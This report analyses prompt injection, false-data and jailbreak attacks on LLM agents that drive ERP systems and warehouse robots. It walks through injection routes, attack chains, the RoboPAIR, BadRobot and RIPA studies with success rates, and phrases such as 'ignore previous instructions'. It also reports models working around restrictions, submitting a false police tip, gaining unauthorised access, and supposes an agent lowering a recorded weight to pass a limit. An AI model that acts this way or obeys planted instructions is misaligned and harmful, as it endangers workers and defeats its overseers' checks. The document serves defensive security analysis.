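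The orchestrator was in the best position to stop this order, because it is the last program before the radio link and handles exact speeds and destinations. But in the modelled design it only checks whether the plan is well formed, not whether the values are within safe limits or the mission permits the requested function. Nagaraja and colleagues call the missing part a semantic firewall, an independent check of what a plan would do. Without one, safety depends entirely on the model's training to refuse, which the attacker is trying to overcome.

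An instruction from outside leads to an unsafe movement order only if it reaches the model, the model produces an unsafe plan, and no later check catches that plan. A company can therefore use a later check to stop the order even if it cannot prevent the first two steps.

Someone places written instructions in view of the external camera. The vision encoder includes the words in its description of the scene, and the prompt builder adds this description to the prompt. The model then receives the words along with the operator's task and may act on them.

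The vision encoder or the prompt builder should have marked the words as camera input with no authority to change the task. Neither did, because the encoder is designed to describe the scene and the prompt builder to combine whatever it receives. With older image recognition, a manipulated picture could make a robot mistake one object for another, but in this design it can change the whole plan, because the encoder's output becomes text that the model may treat as an instruction.

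*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 published attacks and 61 defences. It points out that the camera can work perfectly in an attack that uses a written sign. The system reads the sign correctly but gives it authority that a sign should not have. A filter for malicious wording does not solve this, because even a harmless sentence such as "turn left" should not override the operator's task. Better image recognition does not help either, although it may help against attacks that distort the image itself.

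Some model providers let their models call outside services while working on an answer. An attacker who controls one of these services can return a reference text with a false site rule, such as one that suspends obstacle avoidance in a certain area. The model then returns a plan based on that rule.

The interaction manager should have checked the outside service's reply, because it handles everything that passes between the edge server and the model. But the model fetched the reply inside the provider's infrastructure, so only the provider could have inspected it, and the edge server has no record that the model consulted an outside source. If the orchestrator calls the service itself, the company can at least see the reply.

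A check by the orchestrator could interrupt all three chains, because it examines the finished plan and works regardless of where the bad instruction came from. The check still requires reliable information about the robot and its surroundings, and an intruder can corrupt that information by tampering with the return messages at the fifth crossing. For example, if the intruder changes a status message to report that a failed obstacle manoeuvre succeeded, the orchestrator plans the next step from the wrong position.

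None of the modelled programs keeps a log protected against later changes. After an accident, the company therefore could not reliably establish whether an operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or network interference had caused it.

### Entry routes in an ERP system

Nagaraja and colleagues modelled one robot without any business software, so applying their method to an ERP system is an extrapolation. In the fictional warehouse, the first trust boundary would surround the ERP system, the WMS and the program that runs the agent. The second would surround the fleet manager, the forklifts and the robot arms. Suppliers, customers, hauliers and the model provider would be outside both.

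This setup differs from the single robot in two important ways. First, more software sits between the model and the machine, and it checks more. The WMS can reject a task for a pallet that does not exist, and the fleet manager can reject a destination that no forklift can reach, but neither checks why the agent requested the task. Second, the ERP system stores what it receives. When the agent copies a figure from a supplier's document into an item's record, the figure becomes part of the company's own data. Unless the company also stores the source, the next program that reads the record has no way to identify the figure as coming from outside.

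The table lists six routes by which text or data from outside could reach the agent.

| Route | Who can write there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier documents | Suppliers, or anyone who controls a supplier's mailbox | On arrival, to compare them with orders and stock |
| Free-text fields in records | Customers, hauliers and staff | Whenever a job involves that order, item or address |
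| Service tickets | Staff, customers and repair firms | When it looks into a fault or checks whether equipment is usable |
| Package labels | Anyone who packs or handles the goods | After a camera or scanner has turned the label into text |
| Connected tools | Whoever runs the outside service, or an intruder there | In the middle of a job, as the reply to a tool call |
| Stored agent memory | The agent, using material from any of the other routes | At the start of a later job that seems related |

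A supplier's document is the most obvious route, because the agent's job is to read it. Free-text fields are easier to overlook. A customer's delivery remark may have been in the database for weeks before the agent retrieves it while answering a routine query. Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, demonstrated the mechanism in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* with a test agent that translates questions into database queries and summarises the results. In one scenario, a customer service employee asks for a customer's purchase record, and the result includes text that an attacker has stored in a field for feedback or delivery instructions. The text makes the model send a fraudulent email to the employee's colleagues instead of summarising the record.

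The employee in this scenario asks an ordinary question and has no contact with the attacker. The damage comes from what the agent can do after reading the result, which was sending email in Park's scenario and could be creating a transport task in the warehouse.

Service tickets often describe the state of equipment. A ticket that reports a damaged rack as repaired could lead the agent to make that rack available again. The ticket doesn't have to contain an instruction, because releasing repaired racks may be part of the agent's work.

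The risk from a package label depends on what reads it. A conventional barcode scanner extracts a number that the warehouse management system uses to look up a record, so an attacker has little room to insert instructions. A vision model given a photo of the whole label reads everything printed on it, including any instructions an attacker has added. Liu and colleagues list labels, QR codes, signs and screens as carriers of such attacks. A humanoid robot that uses a vision model to scan incoming goods and reports to an ERP agent could therefore pass a stranger's text to that agent.

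Connected tools include freight trackers, supplier portals, web searches and the robots' own reporting systems. For example, a false report that a robot arm has emptied a pallet could lead the agent to schedule new goods for a place that is still full.

### Why a poisoned record can act again

A poisoned record can take effect each time the agent retrieves it, whereas a malicious email attachment is dangerous when somebody opens it. Retrieving records is a basic function of an ERP system. The attacker does not have to be connected at that moment or know which job will trigger the text, and the supplier's mailbox may have been secured long before.

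Suppose the agent opens an item's record three times a week, and a planted remark has a 1% chance of misleading it each time. The agent would read the remark 78 times in half a year, so if the readings were independent, the remark would have about a 54% chance of working at least once. Real readings are not fully independent, since a model tends to react to the same text in similar ways. But the agent's task changes between readings, and the company may switch to another model, so a remark that had no effect in January may have one in June.

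Text from outside can also persist in the agent's own memory. Many agents save notes on finished jobs and look them up when a similar job comes in. They often keep these notes in a vector store, a database that represents each text as a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Park describes how an attacker can submit an entry through a feedback form, which the system saves in such a store. When a later user asks about a related subject, the system retrieves the attacker's entry because its title is similar enough. Several users can trigger the same entry over time without knowing it exists.

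Nagaraja and colleagues likewise conclude that if harmful text from any of the three chains enters their robot's session memory or stored safety rules, the prompt builder inserts it again in later planning rounds. Harmful text in the safety rules is worse, because the model then receives the attacker's text where the operator's own rules should be.

Summaries can make a malicious entry harder to find. Suppose the agent reads a haulier's remark that a certain customer's pallets always go out through bay 3, and saves this in its notes as a site rule. The note omits the haulier's name and the original wording, and deleting the remark from the order record leaves the rule in place. Liu and colleagues warn that automatic summaries can entrench a malicious entry in this way, because the agent later retrieves it as its own experience. Only two of the 58 attacks in their survey directly target memory,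 retrieved documents or similar context. This count reflects how much researchers have studied such attacks rather than how often they occur, but it means there is little evidence on how long the effect lasts in practice.

An agent can also write a harmful note without any outside attacker. Agents that run out of space for text replace their earlier work with a summary and continue from there. OpenAI reported that some of its models in training wrote text into these summaries that subverted their own later work (cited in Willison, 2026). The case involved software tasks, but a warehouse agent working through a long shift would need such summaries too. A company that checks only text from outside would miss an instruction that the agent wrote for itself.

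### Instructions and false facts

An attacker can give the model false data, such as a wrong weight, stock count or sensor reading, and let it infer what to do. The data contains no command, so a model that ignored every instruction from outsiders would still be exposed.

Liu and colleagues call the two properties instruction integrity and fact integrity. In their example, a robot receives a forged position for an object. It still follows the user's instruction, but its plan is wrong because the information is false, even though the planning is sound. In the warehouse, a stock count that falsely shows zero could make the agent order a replacement pallet to a location that is already full.

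The two kinds of attack require different checks. A company can look for injected instructions in the text itself, for example by searching a delivery note for sentences addressed to an AI system. A false weight looks like any other weight, so the company can discover it only by comparing it with something else, such as a scale reading, an earlier delivery or the product's technical drawing.

This also limits what a check just before the movement can achieve. Of the 61 defences in the survey, 46 cover the stage at which a plan becomes an action or a tool call, and only eight cover the stored picture of the world that the plan relies on. A program that compares a pallet's weight with a rack's limit is useful against an agent that ignores the limit, but if the weight is false, the program uses the same figure as the agent and approves the order. Liu and colleagues warn that a plan checker can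 work flawlessly in such a case and still give a false impression of safety.

Some inputs fall between the two categories. The false site rule in the third attack chain is worded as a fact about what the site permits, but it has the same effect as an instruction to ignore a safety measure. A filter that checks only for commands could miss it. A company would have to decide which sources may change a rule, however the text is phrased.

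### The altered weight

Suppose the fictional warehouse stores pump housings on pallets that weigh 1,200 kg when full, and the item's ERP record contains this weight. Someone who controls the supplier's mailbox sends a delivery note that gives the weight as 700 kg. The agent has to find a storage bay (one compartment of a rack) for a newly arrived pallet.

| Step | What happens | Why it looks routine |
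|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the delivery note with the weight of 700 kg | Suppliers do send new weights when they change a product or its packaging |
| 2 | The agent changes the recorded weight from 1,200 kg to 700 kg | Keeping records in line with suppliers' documents is part of its job, and its account has the right to edit them |
| 3 | The agent asks the WMS for a free storage bay, and the WMS offers one rated for 1,000 kg | The WMS compares the two records correctly, and 700 kg is below the limit |
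| 4 | The agent creates a task to store the pallet there | The warehouse stores incoming pallets all day, and the task comes from an authorised account |
| 5 | The fleet manager sends a forklift | The route is free and the forklift can reach the bay |
| 6 | The forklift sets down the pallet and reports completion, and the ERP system records the new location | The machine has done exactly what the order required |

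The bay now holds 200 kg more than its rated load. The WMS would have rejected the move at step 3 if the recorded weight had been correct, so the rule worked. The checks compare one record with another or test whether the forklift can carry out the order. None compares the record with the actual pallet, as a scale at the entrance would.

A 42% drop in weight is unusual, so the agent might have caught the error at step 2 by comparing the weight with earlier deliveries and asking a member of staff before changing anything. Whether an agent does this depends on its instructions and model. A smaller change would be harder to notice, but it could cause only a smaller overload. The WMS accepts a bay only if the recorded weight is no higher than the limit, so a record that is 50 kg too low can overload a bay that holds one pallet by at most 50 kg.

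The weight is master data, so the change also affects every later pallet of these pump housings until somebody corrects the figure. By then, the delivery note that caused the change may be in an archive and the pallets in a dozen different racks.

An attacker could cause the same movements, through identical tool calls, by injecting an instruction into the delivery note that tells the agent to change the weight. A filter or a careful model might detect that instruction. A false weight is harder to detect because it is only a number in the expected place, but the attacker has to know or guess how the company uses that number.

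### Errors without an attacker

The same six steps can follow from an honest mistake. A clerk at the supplier could type the wrong figure or give the weight of a half-full pallet, or the agent could take the number from the wrong column of a table. A safeguard that catches the false weight works whether or not somebody intended the error.

Agents also make errors that no false input explains. On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an account of actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites and servers although nobody had intended them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

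- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

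Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software catches such behaviour reliably.

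This habit could matter in a warehouse. Suppose that the unloading area is full, the agent has to clear it, and the only free storage bays are rated for 1,000 kg. The WMS rejects the task of moving a 1,200 kg pallet into one of them. An agent that looks for a workaround could lower the recorded weight and submit the task again. The result would be the same as in the attack, but without an attacker or a false delivery note. The agent in the fictional warehouse has far fewer tools than a model with a web browser, and so fewer workarounds, but permission to edit weights is enough to get around a weight limit.

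A draft transport task moves nothing until the model releases it, just as a form has no effect on anyone else until the model submits it. A model that submits a form when it should have stopped could also release a task that it should have left as a draft.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier and more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Warehouses that test agents on a digital copy of the site face a similar risk. If someone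 mistakenly connects the test agent to the live fleet manager, the agent may keep treating real forklifts as simulated ones.

The comparison is limited, since none of the accounts describes a machine moving. The models in the four security incidents were also in a very different situation from an agent that stores pallets, because their task was to attack systems and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Rijo notes that the October account omits both the number of incidents and the share of runs in which they occurred, so it can't be used to estimate how often a warehouse agent would go wrong.

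A filter also classified the false police tip as worthless, but a valid transport task from an authorised account would probably not go through such a filter. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. In that time, the forklifts in the fictional warehouse would make nearly half a million movements.

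## How often do these attacks succeed in experiments?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended action takes place. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes within a single study. They depend heavily on what the researchers count as a success, how the attacker reaches the model and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Jailbreaking robots in 2024

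Early experiments with real machines used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to do something its training should make it refuse. The attacker was the robot's user, who spoke or typed to it directly.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for such wordings. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers it. A second model scores how fully the answer complies with the request, and a third scores whether the robot could run its commands. The first model uses these scores to improve the request, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

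The researchers attacked three systems. Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia, only wrote driving plans for short video clips. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, took its plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Go2, Unitree's robot dog, passed spoken commands to GPT-3.5. For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful actions, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into pedestrians, and ran five trials per action.

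| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Second request that leaves out the harmful details | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR, an earlier program for attacking chatbots | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

For one of the actions, the researchers asked the Jackal and the Go2 to knock warehouse shelves over onto a person. Neither robot complied with a plain request in any of the ten trials, but both complied every time when the request used RoboPAIR's wording.

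PAIR did badly on the Jackal because its requests often led to commands that misused the robot's programming interface. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general difference between robots and chatbots, since an attack on a robot needs a harmful plan that the machine can also execute. Attackers can probably meet this requirement more easily with an ERP agent, because its vendor has built it to fill in valid tool calls.

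The second row of the table needs careful interpretation. After refusing to deliver a bomb, for example, the robot was asked to walk forward one metre and sit down. The refused request was still in the model's input, but the new one described only a harmless movement. Transport tasks are nearly always worded just as harmlessly. Nothing in the wording of "Bring pallet 7 to bay 12" gives a model a reason to refuse, even if the pallet is too heavy for the bay.

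The researchers got the Go2 to recite its hidden instructions, used RoboPAIR to search for wordings that worked on OpenAI's models with those instructions, and then read the finished requests aloud to the robot. An attacker who knows which model and instructions an ERP vendor uses could test wordings in the same way before sending any documents to a customer.

*BadRobot* (2024) tested more requests on more models. The researchers wrote 277 harmful requests for robots and gave them to five models, including GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Without a jailbreak, the requests produced a harmful action in 24% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. With the most effective of three jailbreak methods, they did so in 54% to 88% of cases. Requests for sabotage succeeded especially often, in 54% to 79% of cases without a jailbreak.

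*BadRobot* then tested GPT-4-turbo on two real robot arms, with 35 requests for each method. The three jailbreak methods succeeded in 69% of these trials on average, and plain requests in 23%. The jailbreaks had averaged 71% on the same model without an arm, so using real hardware barely reduced their success rate.

The team also found that a model could refuse a movement in its text while still including that movement in its structured output. The same mismatch would matter in an ERP agent, because the WMS executes the tool call even if the accompanying text refuses the action.

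The models in both studies are now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. It counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The Claude models resisted most attacks, but the test involved no robot. Huang and colleagues, who found ten flaws in the Go2 robot, report that its safety rules work inconsistently across languages.

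### RIPA, a robot that reads labels

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, studied an attacker who can change the text on an object that a robot reads. A supplier who writes a delivery note is in a similar position, because the supplier never talks to the agent as its user.

The robot was a simulated TurtleBot3, a small research robot running on ROS 2. Text-recognition software extracted the label's text, and a language model used it to choose between fixed actions such as "move to zone A" and "move to zone B". Ordinary code then converted the choice into a velocity command. The model therefore had only task authority, like the agent in the fictional warehouse.

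The genuine label sends the robot to zone A. Dorzhiev tested three ways of adding an instruction to go to zone B: an explicit order to ignore the previous instructions, a new line that imitates a system message, and markers like those some models use to set off instructions. An attack succeeded if the robot went to zone B. Each of five models received each variant 100 times. The table lists the number of successes for each model, ordered by number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

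| Model | Parameters | Open order | Imitation system message | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, about 13 billion active at a time | 99 | 93 | 61 |

Across all models and variants, 1,253 of 1,500 attacks (83.5%) succeeded. A model's size did not predict its resistance. Attacks succeeded in every run against both the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the smallest model. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters never followed the open order, but they failed every time when the attack avoided phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Dorzhiev suggests that their training taught them to resist such phrases, but did not test this explanation.

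The comparison includes only one model of each size, and the models also differ in maker, training and hosting. It shows that a larger model can be less resistant than a smaller one, but not whether size caused the difference.

The DeepSeek model's 61% also shows why the number of runs matters. Dorzhiev had measured 100% for the same variant in only five runs. At a true rate of 61%, five runs in a row would all succeed about 8% of the time. RoboPAIR's five out of five for a single action could likewise easily come from a true rate of 60% or 70%, although 35 out of 35 across all seven actions is much stronger evidence of a high rate. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs. The 61% is probably too low, because 15 of those 100 runs ended without a command when the model's server took too long, and Dorzhiev counted them as failures. Among the other 85 runs, 72% succeeded.

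Dorzhiev tried the same three attacks as synthetic speech, which software transcribed for the DeepSeek model. In the variant with imitation markers, the transcription destroyed the markers and got nearly every word or its punctuation wrong, but the attack still succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. The one failure was a timeout. A company therefore can't count on poor transcription to make an attack harmless.

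Dorzhiev built a text filter that stopped every attack wording it had rules for, but reworded or disguised instructions got past it in about 10% of the trials that used them.

### False range readings

In another part of the experiment, the attacker gave the model no instructions. The robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, normally supplies 360 readings around the robot. A program groups them into eight directions and writes a description, such as "front: close". This description goes into the system prompt, the part of the model's input that also holds its standing instructions. The text filter did not inspect the description.

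Dorzhiev replaced the readings with false ones and ran each variant 30 times on the DeepSeek model.

| False readings | Robot's response | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, all other directions clear | Turned left | 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles 0.3 metres away in all eight directions | Stopped | 30 of 30 |
| Front clear, obstacles in the other seven directions | Stopped | 30 of 30 |

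In the third variant, the false readings still showed a clear path straight ahead, but the robot stopped because the model judged that it was boxed in.

The logs looked normal because each response matched the recorded readings. An investigator would see an obstacle followed by a turn or a stop, as expected. A monitor that checks the command against the same readings would also approve it. The altered pallet weight would leave a similar record, because the storage task would be correct for the recorded weight.

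The 100% rate reflects the model's lack of a second source to check the readings against, rather than the attacker's skill. The attacker also needs access to the robot's internal network and, as Dorzhiev points out, could use that access to send velocity commands directly if the operator has not switched on ROS 2's security functions. But false readings are harder to notice than strange commands. Dorzhiev used no live sensor data in this test, not even from the simulator, so it is unclear how well the attack would work if real readings were arriving at the same time.

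### Signs, shared messages and forced stops

Other researchers have delivered the same kinds of attack in different ways. Liu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 15 August 2026, list *CHAI* and *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. *CHAI* placed written commands in simulated and physical scenes. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* put instructions on real objects and tested them on robots that use a language model to interpret camera images. Both are relevant to a warehouse where a robot reads whole package labels.

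The survey also includes experiments in which one robot misleads another. *InfectBot* examined how unsafe actions spread from one compromised robot to others, and *When Prompts Control Robots* combined instructions in the robots' surroundings with messages passed between robots. In a warehouse, a status report from a robot's model could similarly reach the ERP agent, and staff probably wouldn't read it first.

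Some attacks try to stop the robot. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* used wording that triggers a robot's caution, making it repeatedly refuse to act or halt. It tested this in simulation and on a real robot, including with sound. *FreezeVLA* used altered images to freeze a simulated robot. These attacks are awkward to defend against because stopping is often the right response to a warning. A note that oil has spilled in bay 12 should keep forklifts away until somebody has looked, even if the note turns out to be false. An attacker who can send such notes for every bay could halt the warehouse without endangering anyone.

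### Frontier models and indirect injection

The most capable models resist attacks much better than the small models in *RIPA*, although no one has given them the same test. Developers publish their own test results in documents called system cards, and Anthropic provides unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* report results for earlier models, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports them for Opus 5. Gray Swan, named in the table, is a security company that runs prompt injection tests.

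| Model | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Writing code, no added safeguards | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
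| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
| Opus 5 | Web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |

Progress is clearest on the Gray Swan test, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. The table no longer covers Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company presents as an upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

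Success rates depend as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. A company therefore cannot apply a rate measured in another setting to an agent that reads delivery notes.

Safeguards around the model also account for much of the improvement. VentureBeat, citing the system card, reports that they cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software. A company that runs the same model inside an ERP agent has to find out which of these safeguards it gets and which it must build itself.

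Even a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios does not rule out successful attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in about one in 20 such tests. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, because they look for cases that nobody has tested.

Other developers' results are hard to compare with these. The April 2026 system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, which tests known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and outside services. A link to an ERP system is a connector, so the test is relevant, but it gives little information about new attacks. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be completely solved.

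### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Against Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so the independence assumption works fairly well for 10 attempts and badly for 100. This is probably because some targets are weaker than others. Attacks on the weak ones succeed early, which leaves later attempts mostly aimed at targets that resist nearly every wording.

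If attempts were independent, Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt and about 13% within 100 attempts. If Opus 5 follows the pattern for Opus 4.5, the real figure for 100 attempts would probably be lower, but still well above 2%.

Someone who controls the mailbox of a supplier to the fictional warehouse could easily make 15 attempts by sending three documents with each of five deliveries. This attacker's job is in some ways harder than a tester's, because RoboPAIR used each answer to improve the next request, whereas a supplier often gets no reply that reveals what the agent did. Each failed attempt also leaves a suspicious document in the company's archive, which helps the defenders only if somebody looks at it.

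### Tests on business records

In the experiment closest to an ERP system, the security vendor Reco tested an agent in Salesforce's customer-management software, with Anthropic's Fable as the model. Reco planted a fake internal routing note in a potential customer's record. The note contained an instruction, unrelated to the user's request, to look up a different company's deals. The agent had explicit instructions to treat the contents of records as data, never follow instructions in them and flag any it found. It followed the note anyway and sent the query.

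Reco's example is a single demonstrated failure, so it provides no success rate. It does show that a capable recent model can break a clear rule against the attack. The resulting tool call only read data. A call that changes a weight or creates a transport task would use the same mechanism, but a model might be more careful before changing something, and the example does not test that.

In Park's demonstration, text stored in a customer database made an agent send a fraudulent email. This supports the same point for an action with an effect outside the agent. Neither test involved stock, a WMS or a machine.

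### What researchers have studied least

Liu and colleagues sorted their 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies by the part of the system that an attacker reaches or a defence protects. One study can count in several rows. The last column applies their categories to an ERP link.

| Part of the system | Attack studies | Defence studies | Where it occurs in an ERP link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 | Label readers, sensors on robots |
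| Actions, code and tool calls | 29 | 46 | Requests that create transport tasks |
| Memory, retrieved documents and tool results | 2 | 2 | ERP records, supplier documents, the agent's notes |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 | Gateways, the link to the fleet manager, models in the cloud |
| Messages between agents or robots | 4 | 4 | A business agent that passes tasks to a robot's own model |

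An ERP link consists mostly of the items in the last three rows, but most attack studies concern what a robot sees or how it turns a plan into movement. Of the 58 studies, 25 targeted vision-language-action models, the kind that Cyberwave trains, and 14 targeted ordinary language models.

The field is also very young, with 30 of the attack studies dating from the first seven and a half months of 2026. The counts reflect academic attention, and researchers may favor sensor attacks partly because existing simulators make them easy to measure. Testing an attack on an ERP record requires realistic business data, a WMS and a fleet manager, which companies rarely share.

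### How far the results apply to a warehouse

In *RIPA*, the robot went to the wrong one of two permitted places, just as a forklift might take a pallet to the wrong bay. This is close to the outcome that matters for an agent with task authority. A simulation can count such errors reliably because the destination depends on the model's choice, but it is less useful for estimating damage. Ma and colleagues argue that small differences in position, material or contact can determine whether the same action is safe or dangerous. For example, a stack of boxes may stand in a simulator when a real, badly packed stack would fall.

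Real sites also have controls that most of these experiments lack. The WMS and the fleet manager would reject some of the orders that a research robot executes. Attacks that request impossible or plainly forbidden movements would therefore succeed less often, but the controls would hardly reduce the success rate of attacks that submit a valid task with the wrong pallet.

The 83.5% attack success rate in *RIPA* is probably too high an estimate for an ERP agent that uses a frontier model with current safeguards. It may be more realistic for small models that run on the robots themselves, such as those in LLMind 2.0. A well-protected business agent could pass along an instruction from a supplier without acting on it, and a weaker model on a robot might then follow it.

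The injection rates also cover only planted instructions, not false facts such as a wrong weight. The closest experiment to a false weight is the range-sensor test, in which the attacker succeeded in all 90 runs. That test used only one model, which had no way to check the reading, so it cannot show how often a frontier model would question a pallet whose recorded weight had fallen by 42%.

No published experiment appears to start with a manipulated ERP record or supplier document and end with an industrial machine moving. Multiplying the existing rates for separate stages would not give a reliable overall rate. The rate for a browser agent, the share of tasks that a warehouse management system (WMS) accepts and the rate for a robot's own model come from different systems with different definitions of success. The stages also affect one another. If the agent accepts a false weight, the WMS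 is more likely to accept it too, because both use the same record.

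## What harm can a wrong movement order do, and what will safety equipment stop?

A wrong movement is harder to undo than a wrong figure in an invoice. A clerk can correct the figure with a second entry, and usually nobody is harmed in the meantime. Nagaraja and colleagues note that an injected instruction that would only make a chatbot write misleading text can, in a robot, contribute to a collision or drive the machine into a restricted zone. They therefore treat safe physical behaviour as a separate security objective, alongside the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

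A second transport task can bring a pallet back from the wrong bay, but it cannot undo a fall or an injury. Staff also have little time to intervene, because a machine may well finish a wrong movement before anybody reads the log entry.

The people at risk are often not the model's users. A chatbot user can doubt an answer, but a haulier's driver waiting at bay 12 has not seen the delivery note that misled the agent and does not know that a model chose the bay.

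Small errors can also add up. Suppose a robot arm stacks ten identical, evenly filled boxes, each 40 cm wide, and places each one 4 cm to the left of the box beneath it. A check that tolerates 5 cm per box would accept every placement. Once the tenth box is on, the combined centre of gravity of the upper nine lies exactly above the edge of the bottom box, and the stack is about to tip. A stack a few boxes shorter would stand, but it could tip if a forklift carrying it braked.

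### How far a loaded truck travels before it stops

Take a forklift that weighs 4,000 kg with its pallet and drives at 2 m/s, slightly faster than a brisk walk. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

½ × 4,000 kg × (2 m/s)² = 8,000 joules, or 8 kJ

An 80 kg person who fell 10 metres would hit the ground with about as much energy as the moving truck has. In a collision, the truck transfers only part of its energy to the person, but someone caught between the truck and a rack cannot be pushed aside.

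The stopping distance has two parts. During the delay *t* before the brakes act, the truck continues at its full speed *v*. It then slows at a rate *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

The table assumes braking at 1 m/s², which means that the truck loses 1 m/s of speed every second.

| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
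| 0.5 s, with safety equipment on board | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| 2 s, waiting for a language model's reply | 4 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| 10 s, waiting for a slow reply | 20 m | 2 m | 22 m |

If somebody steps into the aisle 4 metres ahead, the truck with onboard safety equipment stops 1 metre short of them. The truck that waits two seconds for a model's reply is still moving at full speed when the reply arrives, and by then it has reached the person. To stop within 3 metres despite this delay, it would always have to drive slower than 1.2 m/s.

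Two seconds is also an optimistic assumption, because a cloud model has no guaranteed maximum reply time and no reply arrives if the connection fails. The reply may also be wrong, particularly if an attacker has misled the model. Collision avoidance must therefore not depend on the model. The model can choose the pallet and the bay, but equipment on the truck must decide when to brake.

### The safety layer on an automated forklift

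Early automated vehicles carried a contact strip that stopped them when they touched something. They had to move slowly enough to stop after contact without injuring anyone, according to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, by the sensor maker SICK. SICK credits the safety laser scanner, which detects people without touching them, with allowing higher speeds.

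The scanner sweeps a laser beam across a flat area, usually close to the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers program the scanner with a protection zone, the area that must be clear while the truck moves. Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners* also describes a warning zone farther out. A person or object in the warning zone triggers an alarm, and one in the protection zone stops the vehicle. The scanner switches between stored zones as the vehicle changes direction, and it prevents the vehicle from starting while somebody is too close. For the truck in the calculation, the protection zone would have to reach at least 3 metres ahead, plus a margin for measurement errors.

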